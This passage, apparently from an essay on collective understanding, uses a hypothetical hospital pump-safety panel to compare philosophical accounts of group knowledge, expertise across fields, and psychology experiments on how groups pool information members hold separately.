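The noise resembles a cross-field flaw, and Boyd's explanation of how Dependable would trace it depends more on communication than on trust. Dependable's mechanics talk to one another, while Dysfunctional's barely do. Mechanics in a third shop might trust one another completely but never talk, each checking one part and passing the car on. They would rely on one another as Boyd requires, but they would never learn what caused the noise. The pump panel first worked this way. Each reviewer checked one field and left the rest to colleagues,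 and the false claim got through even though they all knew that nobody could review the whole case alone.

The example is also awkward for safety committees because rechecking other people's work is a large part of their job, and in Boyd's story the failing shop, Dysfunctional, is the one that rechecks. But his definition allows rechecking. A nurse who asks the engineer to demonstrate that the pump keeps running after the alarm still relies on him for the demonstration. Dysfunctional fails because its checks are haphazard and nobody combines the results.

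Uygun Tunç (2023), in *The subject of knowledge in collaborative science*, treats checking as part of what makes a group competent. Her main example is high-energy physics, where members of an experiment cross-check and monitor one another, nested committees review the work, and separate experiments such as ATLAS and CMS validate each other's results. She argues that physicists need not examine everything themselves if this shared criticism is reliable and they can find out its results. In her account, checking gives members good reason to rely on one another. A safety committee therefore needs more than the mutual reliance in Boyd's definition. Somebody must also have checked the work that members rely on, and the results must reach the people whose conclusions depend on them.

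### What a group endorses

Malfatti gives a different argument that a group can understand something that none of its members understands. On her definition, understanding a phenomenon requires reasonably endorsing an adequate and intelligible epistemic mediator that accounts for it. For the pump panel, the mediator is the safety case. It is adequate if a suitably prepared person can get accurate information from it, and intelligible to people who can reason with it. Endorsing it means considering it good enough for finding things out. The endorsement is reasonable if the safety case is better than the available alternatives, including any that the panel should have considered, and fits what the panel already accepts.

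She first imagines a panel of experts who must quickly recommend a treatment for COVID-19. They have several intelligible accounts of the disease, but these lead to incompatible treatments. The experts agree on which factors matter but not on how much weight to give them, so each prefers a different account. They settle on the one that everyone ranked second, and it turns out to be the best. No expert personally endorses that account, so none of them understands the disease. But the panel has committed itself to the right account, so one might say that the panel understands the disease.

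Malfatti has two worries about this verdict. The panel may only have accepted the account, since it chose a decision procedure and adopted whatever account the procedure produced. It was also lucky, because another procedure could easily have produced a worse choice. Philosophers disagree about whether understanding can come from luck, but a hospital would have little reason to trust a safety panel that had reached the right answer in this way.

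Malfatti's other example, the science teachers who privately deny human-caused climate change, is meant to avoid both problems. The teachers form a research group, study the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, and agree to keep their private views out of the group's work. They treat the opinion of climate scientists as evidence the group cannot ignore. The group's position is therefore based on evidence and is not correct by accident. It also lasts as long as the group does, so the members would explain the same theory if another school invited the group. Malfatti concludes that the group endorses the theory and understands climate change, while each teacher merely accepts the theory for the day.

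Every teacher nevertheless comprehends the theory, so the group differs from its members in what it endorses, not in what it comprehends. On the pump panel, by contrast, all three reviewers endorsed the safety case, but none saw where it failed. Malfatti concedes in a note that the theory is intelligible to the group only because it is intelligible to each teacher. She replies that one could change the story, as Boyd does, so that the group can do things its members cannot do alone. She also argues that understanding has several requirements, and that a group can differ from its members on any one of them. The second reply may be enough to refute the summative view, but it gives a committee no reason to think it can comprehend a report when each member comprehends only part of it.

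The teachers' group also has an advantage that many committees lack, because it was formed for one event and has no other views. Malfatti says that nothing in the group's outlook conflicts with the theory, but that is easy for such a group. A regulator with decades of earlier rulings would have to make a new endorsement consistent with them.

### Whose abilities are they?

Delarivière (2020), in *Collective Understanding*, defines understanding something solely as having enough of the abilities appropriate to it, such as explaining it in different words, applying it in practice and saying what would follow if things had been different. A wide range of such abilities is much harder to fake than a single memorised answer. He rejects defining understanding by the feeling of it, because overconfident people have that feeling too. He also objects to defining it by what goes on in a person's mind.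 People can judge from what Euclid did whether he understood geometry, even though nobody can look into his mind.

Groups clearly have abilities, so the remaining question is whether these belong to the group or only to its members. Delarivière's answer draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who holds that something is an agent if one can usefully predict its behaviour by treating it as having beliefs and aims. Applying this to inquiry, Delarivière holds that a group itself understands if treating it as a single inquirer, with its own beliefs, aims and ways of solving problems, explains what it does.

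He compares imaginary groups that take the same carefully designed exam. In the Composite Class, a random collection of experts and non-experts each add their own answers to one exam paper. Many of the answers are correct, but they don't form a coherent whole, and one could predict them only by looking at each student separately. In the Expert Planet, at the other extreme, every inhabitant plays the part of one neuron in an expert's brain, and the planet fills in a gigantic exam paper. Because the planet behaves exactly as the expert would, Delarivière argues that there is as much reason to credit the planet with understanding as to credit the expert. The example is deliberately absurd, and he thinks that if even this group does not understand, no group could. It relies on the philosophical theory that a mind is defined by how it works and not by what it is made of. Critics of that theory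 can still refuse to credit the planet with understanding, as the philosopher Ned Block did with a similar case.

Delarivière draws two criteria from the comparison. The first, macro-systematicity, requires a pattern in the group's behaviour that one can use to predict it without knowing what each member is doing. The Composite Class has no such pattern. But the pattern isn't enough, as he shows with a class that writes down whatever most of its members agree on. That class gives coherent answers, but one could predict them just as easily from the members' opinions, so "the class understands" is only shorthand. He therefore adds a second criterion, emergence, which requires that treating the group as a single inquirer explain more than any description of its members can.

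The cognitive scientist Edwin Hutchins described a real group that may come closer to meeting these criteria. In Boyd's summary, the USS Palau had a serious malfunction, and it took the whole crew to bring the ship safely back to port. Hutchins concluded that neither the captain, the navigator nor the quartermaster chief could have controlled the ship alone. Some of the thinking happened in parallel, some in coordination, and some partly outside anyone's head. Boyd reasons that a complex action usually succeeds because whoever performs it has the necessary knowledge. No sailor had all of that knowledge, so the best explanation may be that the crew as a whole had it. He considers this a reason to take group understanding seriously, but not a proof.

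The Palau is an imperfect model for a safety committee. The ship's arrival in port was evidence that the crew's combined thinking had worked. A panel that approves a pump may get no similar evidence until patients have used it, and even a good safety record would not show that the panel knew why the pump was safe.

### Group understanding as loose talk

Khalifa and Goldberg argue in *Do Scientific Communities Understand?* that a statement such as "the medical community understands how a virus spreads" does not require a community that literally understands anything. They call this position fictionalism. They propose that the statement loosely means that at least one member understands how the virus spreads, partly because of social factors associated with the community, and that this understanding has reached others in a way that follows the community's norms, typically through a peer-reviewed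 publication.

Khalifa and Goldberg agree that scientists depend heavily on one another. One paragraph in a review article about hunger and aggression draws on twelve publications with 67 co-authors. But a scientist who reads and cites these publications is learning from other people, and they see no need to suppose that a collective mind learns too. They make the same point about instruments. Someone who reads the temperature off a thermometer depends on the company that designed it, but it doesn't follow that the reader and the company know the temperature together.

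Khalifa and Goldberg require at least one person to understand, which conflicts directly with Boyd's account. In another of their examples, a laboratory thermometer posts its readings to a website. If no one on the team looks at the thermometer or the website, they say, the team is in a position to know the temperature but does not know it. They would say the same of software that infers causes from data and publishes its results. Hiller and Randall, by contrast, credit the police with knowledge of a printout that no officer had seen.

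Khalifa and Goldberg argue that a group understands something if one member does, even if the rest disagree. They defend the statement that the astronomy community understood planetary orbits in 1543, the year Copernicus published his theory, although most astronomers rejected it. The speaker can add that few astronomers were in a position to appreciate this at the time. The same rule has an unwelcome result for a safety panel. Suppose the nurse alone worked out the flaw and recorded it in the minutes, and her colleagues then outvoted her and approved the pump. Under this rule, it would be acceptable to say that the panel understood the danger, but this would badly mislead a hospital.

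Khalifa and Goldberg limit their account to whole scientific communities, so they do not claim that it covers such a panel. They take no position on laboratories, co-authors or groups outside science, although they think the arguments might extend further. They also claim only that fictionalism does at least as well as its rivals, and leave a detailed comparison for later work.

### Production and possession

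Uygun Tunç also thinks that only individuals know things, but she writes about research collaborations, which are closer in form to a committee. She starts from a dispute over who knows the result of a large physics experiment. Karin Knorr-Cetina, who observed experiments at the CERN laboratory, held that the experiment itself is the knower. Ronald Giere preferred to leave out the knower and say "this experiment has shown that ...". Uygun Tunç objects that, on both views, it is possible that no human being learned anything from the experiments that confirmed the Higgs boson.

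She avoids this by distinguishing the production of knowledge from its possession. A collaboration produces evidence, and individuals come to know what the evidence supports. The production process does not amount to a group belief, she argues, because a collaboration could gather its evidence together and then let a majority, or even one person, decide what to announce. An individual can know a result that the group produced under four conditions:

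1. The group's research process is a reliable way of establishing the evidence.
2. The individual can see how the evidence supports the result.
3. The group has a reliable process of criticism, and the individual can learn its outcome, at least to the extent of knowing whether anyone has found a defeater.
4. The individual contributes significantly to that criticism.

These conditions are meant to resolve a dilemma that the philosopher John Hardwig raised in 1985. If no scientist has all the evidence, it seems that either the group knows, rather than any member, or individuals know things without having the evidence. Uygun Tunç replies that people can know by depending on others, as long as their own expertise contributes significantly.

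Boyd had anticipated the objection that groups only produce understanding and don't have it themselves. He grants that someone who consults several scientists and pieces together their answers is the one who understands. But he argues that Dependable Autobody has no such person. The brake specialist can't deal with steering problems, no single mechanic can handle every fault, and customers treat the shop as the expert on whole cars. So if the understanding exists, it must belong to the shop.

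A critic could answer that the shop produces working cars and correct diagnoses, and each mechanic understands only a part. But the two sides agree on more than their conclusions suggest. Uygun Tunç accepts that a collaboration can have a competence that no member has, but adds that one can always analyse it into the members' skills and how the members are organised. For Delarivière, understanding consists of abilities, so such a competence is most of what group understanding requires. For Uygun Tunç, knowledge requires a belief, and she sees no benefit in attributing beliefs to collaborations beyond those of their members. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether understanding is an ability or a state of mind.

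Her conditions do not carry over easily from knowledge to understanding. The nurse can know that a dose becomes harmful after five minutes because the pharmacologist worked it out and someone competent checked it. She cannot acquire the pharmacologist's understanding of the reasons in the same way, so she will have to ask again if the drug changes.

### A proof too long for one reader

The classification of finite simple groups, a theorem in mathematics, is a hard case for all of these accounts. A group is a collection of operations, such as the rotations of a cube, that one can combine and undo. Finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, much as prime numbers are of whole numbers. According to the theorem, each finite simple group either belongs to one of several infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions. About a hundred mathematicians wrote the proof over several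 decades, and it fills more than ten thousand pages in hundreds of papers. Few people, if any, have read all of it.

Like a safety case, the proof of the classification of finite simple groups divides a large claim into many smaller ones and leaves them to different specialists. Daniel Gorenstein, who led much of the effort, announced in 1983 that it was complete, but the part on quasithin groups depended on a long manuscript that its author had never finished. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith filled the gap with a proof of more than 1,200 pages, published in 2004.

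On the summative view, mathematicians as a body do not understand in full detail why the theorem is true, because hardly any of them do. Boyd could say that they have understood this since 2004, because specialists on each part rely on specialists on the others. In the two decades before that, they relied on one another just as much, but one of the reasons why the theorem is true was missing. Most of them could not tell this from relying on one another, as with the pump panel.

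The individualist accounts fit some features of the case better. Under Uygun Tunç's conditions, a mathematician who follows the overall argument and has helped check part of it can now know that the theorem is true without reading every page. A mathematician who trusted the 1983 announcement arguably did not know it, because the announcement misreported what the checking had established. Khalifa and Goldberg write about empirical science, but if their rule applied here, one person who understood the overall strategy would be enough for the community to understand the proof to some extent. If nobody understands the whole proof in detail, then under this rule the community doesn't either.

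Delarivière's criteria arguably support saying that the community understands the proof. Someone with a question about an obscure step would find it easier to treat "the group theorists" as one expert, who can usually answer it, than to work out who knows which of the hundreds of papers. That is some evidence of a pattern in the community as a whole, though the community might be able to give only an outline of how all the parts fit together.

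### The pump panel before and after its members talk

All of these accounts imply that, before the three reviewers talk, the panel does not understand why the pump is unsafe at night, since none of the reviewers even believes that it is unsafe. On Boyd's account, this is only because the group does not represent the danger, not because the reviewers fail to rely on one another.

Suppose they now meet and put their three facts together. Each of them can then explain the flaw to the hospital, so the panel understands it even on the summative view.

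The hospital asks a harder question that the reviewers could probably answer together, though none could answer it alone. It plans to use a stronger drug, install a second alarm at the nurses' station, and update the software so that the flow halves when the alarm sounds. The pharmacologist can work out how much of the new drug a patient tolerates, the nurse can estimate how much sooner someone will come, and the engineer can say how the update might fail.

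| Account | Does the panel understand the night-time flaw after talking? | Does it understand the pump well enough for the harder question? |
|---|---|---|
| Summative view | Yes | No, because no member does |
| Boyd | Yes | Yes, while the members rely on one another and share what they find |
| Malfatti | Yes, if it reasonably endorses the corrected argument | Only if an argument can be intelligible to a group when no member fully follows it |
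| Delarivière | Yes, as shorthand for its members | It has the abilities, but with only three people this is probably still shorthand |
| Khalifa and Goldberg, extended to committees | Yes, as loose talk about at least one reviewer | No, until one reviewer can put the whole answer together |
| Uygun Tunç, extended to understanding | The panel produced the understanding and the reviewers possess it | The panel can produce an answer, but no one possesses it yet |

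Some of the disagreement may disappear once the panel has worked out its answer, because each reviewer will probably be able to follow it. The disagreement returns with the next change to the pump, and a test can reveal it by asking the panel the same questions as each member separately.

The distinction matters when people leave. If the pharmacologist retires, the nurse and the engineer can still explain why six minutes was too long for the old drug, but neither can work out the limit for a new one. A hospital that had relied on the panel's understanding would need to replace her before consulting the panel again, even though its written finding had not changed.

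## How much must members know of each other's fields?

The nurse and the engineer could not replace a pharmacologist who retired, because they had relied on reasoning they could not do themselves. Boyd's account of group understanding requires members to rely on one another in this way, but it leaves open how much they must know about the work they rely on.

### Relying on what one cannot check

The nurse believes that the dose becomes harmful after five minutes of excess flow. She has not seen the dosing studies, could not have run them, and might not follow them if she read them. But she has good reason to believe that the pharmacologist has good reason to believe it. Hardwig (1985) argues in *Epistemic Dependence* that this is enough to make her belief rational. Otherwise, people would become less rational as their society learned more, because more of their beliefs would depend on evidence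 that only others had.

The nurse's reasons for accepting the five-minute limit are about the pharmacologist's competence, and Hardwig denies that they are evidence for the limit itself. Her acceptance does not strengthen the case for the limit, so three signatures under it may still represent one person's evidence. Almassi (2007), in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, agrees that experts depend heavily on each other but rejects the claim that people who rely on experts have no evidence of their own. Even if the pharmacologist's good record counts as some evidence, two colleagues who rely on it have not made two independent checks of the limit.

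Specialists depend on one another even within a single field. Hardwig's example is a 1983 physics paper with 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data, and five regional groups then measured 300,000 events to isolate 47 of interest. Many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number in the paper. For Hardwig, such cases pose a dilemma about whether the group or its members know the result. If only the group knows it, he suggests, the authors may say "we know" but not "I know". *Epistemic dependence and collective scientific knowledge* (de Ridder, 2014) defends a version of this view, in which knowledge is collective when scientists depend on one another so strongly that they can justify it only together.

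Hardwig also argues, awkwardly for reviewers, that a layperson may raise objections but must let the expert judge their merit, because only the expert fully understands the methods involved. The main exception is when the layperson has reason to doubt the expert's honesty or impartiality. Bias matters less among specialists in the same field, because they can test each other's arguments and will detect it. A panel with one engineer, one nurse and one pharmacologist lacks this protection.

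The panel can use Hardwig's rule to decide who should settle each of its three facts, but not who should notice that the facts conflict, because that question isn't part of any of the three fields.

### Opaque and translucent reliance

Some reviewers can check more of a colleague's work than others. Wagenknecht (2014), in *Opaque and Translucent Epistemic Dependence in Collaborative Scientific Practice*, calls a scientist's dependence on a colleague translucent if she has the expertise to do the colleague's part of the work herself and to assess it in depth, and opaque if she lacks that expertise. A nurse's dependence on another nurse's reading of the alarm log is translucent because she could read the log herself, while her dependence on the engineer's software tests is opaque.

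Wagenknecht adds that many cases fall in between. For example, the engineer could check the arithmetic in a dosing study but couldn't tell whether its patients resembled those on the ward.

She based the distinction partly on fieldwork with two groups. One was an interdisciplinary team in planetary science. The other, described in *The Molecular Biology Laboratory*, had about 35 people from a single discipline, most of them graduate students and postgraduate researchers who had been there for only a couple of years. In another article, *Facing the Incompleteness of Epistemic Trust*, she reported that the scientists in one research team did not fully trust each other. They questioned colleagues whose work they could not assess directly, and judged those colleagues partly by how well they could explain their work. They also relied on hierarchy and on forms of trust that did not depend on knowing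 the person.

This kind of questioning would have exposed the pump's flaw only if it had gone beyond each reviewer's specialty. The pharmacologist could have fully explained the five-minute limit, but she mistakenly accepted the report's two-minute figure for how long an over-infusion lasts, which was outside her field. The nurse and the engineer made similar mistakes. To test a specialist's conclusion, a colleague therefore also has to ask what the specialist has accepted from other people.

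### Speaking a field's language without practising it

Reviewers can ask better questions if they know how people in the other field talk and think. The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans call this interactional expertise, which is fluency in a field's language without the ability to practise it. The ability to do the work is called contributory expertise. *Experiments with interactional expertise* describes interactional expertise as the medium of communication in review committees and interdisciplinary projects.

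*Expertise Revisited I* (Collins and Evans, 2015) bases the idea of interactional expertise on the separation principle. A community needs both language and practice to develop its understanding of the world, but an individual can acquire that understanding through conversation alone. For example, people can learn what it is to play tennis by talking to players for long enough, although the language of tennis would not exist if nobody played. Collins and Evans also propose a strong hypothesis that, in principle, someone with only interactional expertise could do as well as a practitioner in any test that uses language alone. They call this a bold conjecture that may be wrong.

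Collins developed the idea while studying physicists who were trying to detect gravitational waves, which are tiny ripples in space. He could not do their calculations or help build their instruments, but he could argue with them. In 2000 he told Barry Barish, the director of the LIGO detector project, that it was too early to build detectors four kilometres long because a 40-metre prototype had not taught the physicists enough about noise. He had taken this argument from a disaffected scientist on the project. Barish answered that the prototype was already about as precise as it needed to be and that the extra length would supply the rest. Although Collins was an outsider, he understood one specialist's doubt well enough to press another specialist on it.

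### The Imitation Game

Researchers test for interactional expertise with the Imitation Game, in which a judge tries to tell a real member of a group from someone pretending to be one. In an early version, blind people imitated sighted people better than sighted people imitated blind people. Collins and Evans had doubted their own strong hypothesis and ran the tests to find where it failed, so they were surprised when it held up. They think blind people did better because they spend their lives among people who talk about seeing, while few sighted people spend much time among blind people.

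Collins (2016) describes two tests of his expertise in *An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics*. In the first, which *Nature* reported in 2006, he and a gravitational-wave physicist each answered seven technical questions. Nine other physicists in the field read both sets of answers, knowing that one was from Collins. Seven could not tell which set was his, and two picked Collins as the physicist.

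By 2015 he had spent less time with the physicists and wanted to know whether his expertise had faded. This time he used eight questions and added other people for comparison. The markers saw the answers in random order and scored each from 1 to 4, so the maximum was 32. The table shows average scores from three sets of markers.

| Who answered | Marked by four gravitational-wave physicists | Marked by two physicists from other specialties | Marked by two social scientists |
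|---|---|---|---|
| Three gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 22 | 19 |
| Collins | 25 | 18 | 20 |
| Three astronomers and astrophysicists | 19 | 18 | 17 |
| Two social scientists who knew Collins's work | 17 | 18 | 19 |

The astronomers and astrophysicists worked in the same department as the gravitational-wave physicists. The one who did best had attended the physicists' seminars and read their papers for peer-review and policy committees. But neither working nearby nor reviewing papers had made the group fluent in the field. They averaged only 2.4 points per answer, where two points meant "unconvincing".

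The social scientists who marked the answers (last column) gave everyone about the same score, so they could not tell specialists from outsiders. One of the two physicists from other specialties did little better. So a committee member who knows little about a field may be unable to tell whether a confident answer is a good one.

These tests were small, Collins was both the author and the main subject, and no one had to combine facts from two fields. *The Modified Imitation Game* (Arsal, Suss and colleagues, 2021) reports a larger experiment. Eight blind and eight sighted people described how they would cross a busy street, once as themselves and once pretending to belong to the other group. Then 221 judges read or listened to the descriptions and decided which were genuine. The judges included 39 sighted mobility specialists, who had taught blind people to get around for an average of 13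 years.

When judges had to decide whether a description really came from a blind person, their scores correspond to about 68% correct for an unbiased blind judge, 63% for a mobility specialist and 59% for another sighted judge. The difference between the specialists and the other sighted judges was not statistically significant. Years of professional contact with blind people gave the specialists no clear advantage, though the experiment may have been too small to detect one. Length was also a clue that required no expertise, because genuine descriptions averaged 338 words and imitations 184.

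*Clarifying interactional and contributory expertise* (Goddiksen, 2014) considers the distinction useful but finds inconsistencies and vagueness in how Collins and Evans draw it. Rodrigo Ribeiro found that people with more practical exposure to a field tend to understand it better. Collins and Evans reply that such people also hear more of the field's language, so his finding does not show that practice itself improves their understanding. It therefore remains unclear whether the engineer on the pump panel would learn more from long conversations with nurses or from a night on the ward.

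### Knowing who knows what

Interactional expertise takes years to acquire, so few reviewers will have it in all their colleagues' fields. They can manage with less if they know whom to ask. In the 1980s, the psychologist Daniel Wegner introduced the term transactive memory for a group's shared record of which member knows what. He first applied the idea to couples. If one partner always handles the taxes, the other doesn't need to remember the deadline, only who would know it. New information about taxes also goes to the partner who handles them.

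In 1991 Wegner, Ralph Erber and Paula Raymond tested 118 people who had been dating their partners for at least three months. They paired some with their own partners and others with strangers, and gave each pair material to memorise without talking. Couples remembered more than strangers when left to divide the work themselves, but less when the experimenters told each person which topics to remember. The assigned topics may have interfered with the division of labour the couples already had. Similarly, a chair who assigns topics to a long-standing committee may override the division its members already use.

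In a 1995 study, Diane Liang, Richard Moreland and Linda Argote taught students to assemble a transistor radio, training some alone and others in groups of three. A week later, those who had trained together worked in the same groups, while those who had trained alone joined new groups of three. The groups that had trained together recalled more of the procedure and built radios with fewer errors. From video recordings, the researchers concluded that these groups did better mainly because members had learned who was good at what. They had divided up the details to remember, coordinated more smoothly and trusted each other's knowledge more.

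Training together might also have helped simply because the members got used to talking to each other. Moreland and Larissa Myaskovsky tested this in 2000 by training people apart and then giving them written information about each other's skills. Those groups did about as well as groups that had trained together. For committees that meet only a few times a year, a written list of members' skills may therefore partly substitute for long acquaintance.

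But everyone in the radio experiments had learned the same task, and they had a list of who had learned which part best. A list of job titles would not have helped the engineer on the pump panel, because the panel already knew who the nurse was. He did not ask her about response times because he did not realise that he was relying on an answer from her field. It might have helped him to have a list of the questions on which the argument depends, with the name of the person who can answer each.

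Transactive memory also includes knowing how far to trust each person. Collins calls the ability to judge this within a field "domain-specific discrimination", and he feels its loss more than the loss of technical knowledge. When the first detected signal arrived in 2015, he counted 45 people writing to the collaboration's email list and knew only about 20 of them. A few years earlier he would have known perhaps 40. He could look up a technical point in minutes, but he could no longer tell how seriously to take many of the messages. An outside expert who joins a panel for one review has a similar problem.

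### Group experts and shared perspectives

If members cover for each other's gaps in this way, the group itself might be the expert. "Veritistic" accounts of expertise define experts by their true beliefs about a subject. In *What groups can tell us about expertise*, Leitgeb (2025) argues that current versions of these accounts allow for group experts in concept but make them nearly impossible in practice, although groups now do much of the work that individual experts used to do. He proposes a condition that keeps the link to truth but would be easier for real groups to meet.

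Some philosophers look instead at how members interact. According to Uygun Tunç, Orestis Palermos holds that people form a single cognitive system only if they interact continuously and reciprocally, and if their interaction produces abilities beyond the sum of their individual ones. The pump panel was not such a system when its members read the report separately. Even in a panel that was, members would need to learn from one another, and some of what they have to learn is harder to pass on than a fact.

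The nurse can tell the engineer in one sentence that alarms take up to six minutes to answer at night. It is harder to convey how she thinks about a ward, where one nurse looks after many patients and several alarms may need her at once. An engineer who had learned to think this way would ask who would be free to answer any new alarm. *Inquiring to Understand* (2025), a Cambridge doctoral thesis, argues that this is why testimony alone cannot transmit understanding. People have to work together to construct and convey a perspective, which includes what they notice and how they connect it, often using metaphors, stories and pictures. The thesis adds that people can think together without agreeing, so the engineer could learn to use the nurse's perspective and still disagree with her about the pump.

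### What the pump panel needed to know

Each reviewer had relied on a belief from someone else's field without noticing. To catch the error, they needed to recognise that the belief came from outside their own field and know whom to ask about it, but they didn't need to master the other field.

| Reviewer | Borrowed belief | Question to ask | Who can answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | The pump stops when the alarm sounds | What stops the flow? | Engineer |
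| Engineer | Someone answers within two minutes | Is that true on every shift? | Nurse |
| Pharmacologist | An over-infusion lasts about two minutes | Does it ever last longer, and why? | Nurse and engineer together |

The flaw shows only when all three facts are combined, so one private question would not have been enough to find it. For any two of the reviewers to see that they still had to consult the third, they had to know that the safety argument compares how long the excess flow lasts with how long a patient can tolerate it. Every member needs to know that much of the argument, whatever their field.

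A chair or generalist could supply some of this knowledge. A hospital engineer who maintains pumps and talks to nurses every day may have interactional expertise in both fields. So may a former nurse who now works for a device maker. *Trading Zones Revisited* (2017) describes a similar role for astrophysicists who joined gravitational-wave physics. They learned its language and represented astrophysics there, though they no longer practised it.

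People who once knew a field well can fall out of date without knowing it. In the 2015 test, Collins marked down the physicists' answers about why a detector should be underground because he thought the main reason was to escape the effects of wind on air density. That had been correct a decade earlier, but physicists had since found that tiny ripples in the ground mattered more. A former nurse might be just as sure about staffing levels that the hospital has since cut, so it is safer for her to ask about them than to answer from memory.

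The chair also does not have to judge the dosing studies or the software. She could ask all three reviewers to describe, minute by minute, what happens when the alarm sounds at three in the morning. The engineer would say that the flow continues, the nurse that help may take six minutes, and the pharmacologist that harm begins after five. Even with no training in any of the three fields, she could then see that help might arrive too late. This depends on the reviewers mentioning these facts, which group members often fail to do.

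## Do groups pool what their members know?

In many experiments since the 1980s, psychologists have found that groups that held all the necessary facts between them still chose the wrong answer, because they talked mostly about what everyone already knew. On other tasks, such as logic puzzles, groups often do better than their best members. Safety reviews involve both kinds of task.

### The student president experiment

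A hidden profile is an experimental task in which a group can find the best answer only by combining facts that different members hold. In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, Stasser and Titus (1985) introduced the task by asking 228 students to choose the best of three invented candidates for student body president. Each candidate had 16 attributes, such as a grade average or a view on dormitory visiting hours, which other students had rated beforehand. Candidate A had eight positive attributes, four neutral and four negative. Candidates B and C each had four positive, eight neutral and four negative, so the full set of facts favoured A.

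The students worked in groups of four, under one of three conditions. In the first, every member read everything about all three candidates. In the second, each member read all four of A's negative attributes but only two of his eight positive ones, and all four of B's positive attributes but only one of his negative ones. Together the members still had every fact, but B looked best to each of them. In the third, A's merits were hidden in the same way, but B looked best to two members and C to the other two.

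The students read their descriptions, privately recorded a preference and handed the descriptions back. They then wrote down what they remembered and discussed the candidates until they agreed. The experimenters had warned them that other members might have information they lacked.

| What members read | Members who preferred A beforehand | Groups that chose A | Members who preferred A afterwards |
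|---|---|---|---|
| All the facts | 67% | 83% | 85% |
| Different facts, mostly favouring B | 25% | 24% | 20% |
| Different facts, favouring B for half and C for half | 21% | 12% | 17% |

In the two conditions with divided facts, only 18% of the 38 groups chose A. Each member needed to mention just two good points about A for everyone to learn all eight. After the discussion, members instead remembered more of the winning candidate's good points, most of which they had known at the start, and no more of his faults.

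Groups that began with a disagreement were no more likely to choose A, although Stasser and Titus had expected the disagreement to make them exchange more facts. The seven groups that chose A even though the facts were divided among their members all included at least two people who had favoured him from the start.

The pump panel was in much the same position as the groups that started out favouring B. All three reviewers had read the same report, which supported approval, while the facts against approval came from each reviewer's own work.

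### Pooled results

In 2012 Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod combined 65 hidden-profile studies. *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* summarises their analysis, reporting that groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to reach the best decision than groups whose members all had the full information. In *‘I’ve Just Been Pretending I Can See This Stuff!’*, Nicholson, Hopthrow and colleagues (2021) report two correlations from the same analysis, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Decision quality correlated at 0.56 with how many of the available unshared facts a group mentioned, but at only 0.25 with how much of the discussion it spent on them. A panel could therefore discuss night staffing for an hour and gain little if the pharmacologist never mentioned the five-minute limit.

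Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, found a similar pattern in groups of three that had to work out which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. The groups discussed more shared than unshared information, but only the amount of unshared information they discussed affected the quality of their decisions.

*Information Sharing and Team Performance* (Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch, 2009), an earlier and broader analysis, combined 72 studies covering 4,795 groups, including teams outside the hidden-profile tradition. Team performance correlated at 0.50 with sharing facts that only one member had, and at 0.32 with talking openly in general. In hidden-profile tasks, the bias towards discussing shared facts was 0.69, on a scale where equal time for shared and unshared facts would give roughly zero.

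They also found that teams with less to gain from sharing information shared more of it. Sharing correlated at 0.52 with how many members could have reached the right decision alone (only four studies) and at 0.22 with how similar the members were (nine studies). *Design and evaluation of a clinical competency committee*, which describes a committee that assesses trainee doctors, cites contrary research in which mixed groups, compared with uniform ones, shared more information that not every member already knew. It is therefore unclear whether variety itself makes members share less.

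Meeting online does not seem to make sharing worse. In a later analysis of 94 studies, Mesmer-Magnus, DeChurch and colleagues (2011) found that virtual teams shared more unique information than teams that met in person, though they talked less openly overall. *Zoom and its Discontents* reports that Lu and colleagues found no difference between the two settings in unique information sharing or decision quality.

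### Why members leave facts out

Part of the explanation is arithmetic. Suppose each of three members has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know. A fact known to only one member then has a 30% chance of coming up. A fact known to all three has about a 66% chance, because the chance that none of them mentions it is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%. In general, if *n* members know a fact and each mentions it with probability *p*, the chance that it comes up is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. In a group of eight, a fact known to everyone would have about a 94% chance of coming up, while a fact known to one member would still have only a 30% chance.

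A group is even less likely to hear everything it needs to spot a cross-field flaw. The pump panel needs to hear three facts, each known to one person. If each fact has an independent 30% chance of being mentioned, the chance of hearing all three is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or less than 3%.

Psychologists have proposed several other causes:

- **Negotiation.** Members announce which option they prefer and then bargain over it, so they settle the matter before they have gone through the facts.
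- **Confirmation by others.** When one member mentions a shared fact, colleagues can vouch for it. People then consider it more accurate and relevant than a fact that only one person can report.
- **Early preferences.** Someone who has already formed an opinion looks harder for weaknesses in facts that contradict it, and finds more of them.
- **Repetition.** People do not discount a fact sufficiently when they hear it several times, an explanation that *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks* defends.

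### Experiments that separate the causes

These causes normally occur together, so experimenters have to remove some to measure the rest. Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt (2003) replaced the live group with a written transcript. Each participant read some of the facts, formed a preference, and then read an invented discussion in which every fact came up and nobody bargained. Most participants whose first facts had been misleading still did not choose the best option. They rated facts that fitted their preference as better in quality than facts that did not.

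In those transcripts, however, the invented colleagues also confirmed each shared fact. In *Beyond group-level explanations for the failure of groups to solve hidden profiles*, Faulmüller, Kerschreiter and colleagues (2010) separated the effect of this confirmation from that of participants' initial preferences. Participants chose a professor, and A was again the best candidate. The colleagues in the transcript confirmed facts that favoured B, but some participants had first read facts that favoured C. If confirmation had been the main influence, these participants should have moved to B. Only 19% did, while 58% stayed with C. Among participants who initially favoured B, 58% also kept their first choice, so having colleagues confirm it made no visible difference.

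Their second experiment dispensed with the transcript. Participants received three lists of facts, which together showed that A was best.

| How participants received the facts | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| One list, then a first choice, then the other two lists | 25% of individuals |
| All three lists at once, with no first choice | 78% of individuals |
| A single full list with no repeated facts | 87% of individuals |
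| One list each, then a first choice, then a group discussion | 7% of groups |

The first two rows involve the same facts, so the early choice accounts for the large difference between them. Repetition seems to have mattered much less, because the results for the three lists, which repeated the shared facts, were not significantly different from those for the single list, which did not. The samples are small, with 15 to 18 individuals or groups in each row.

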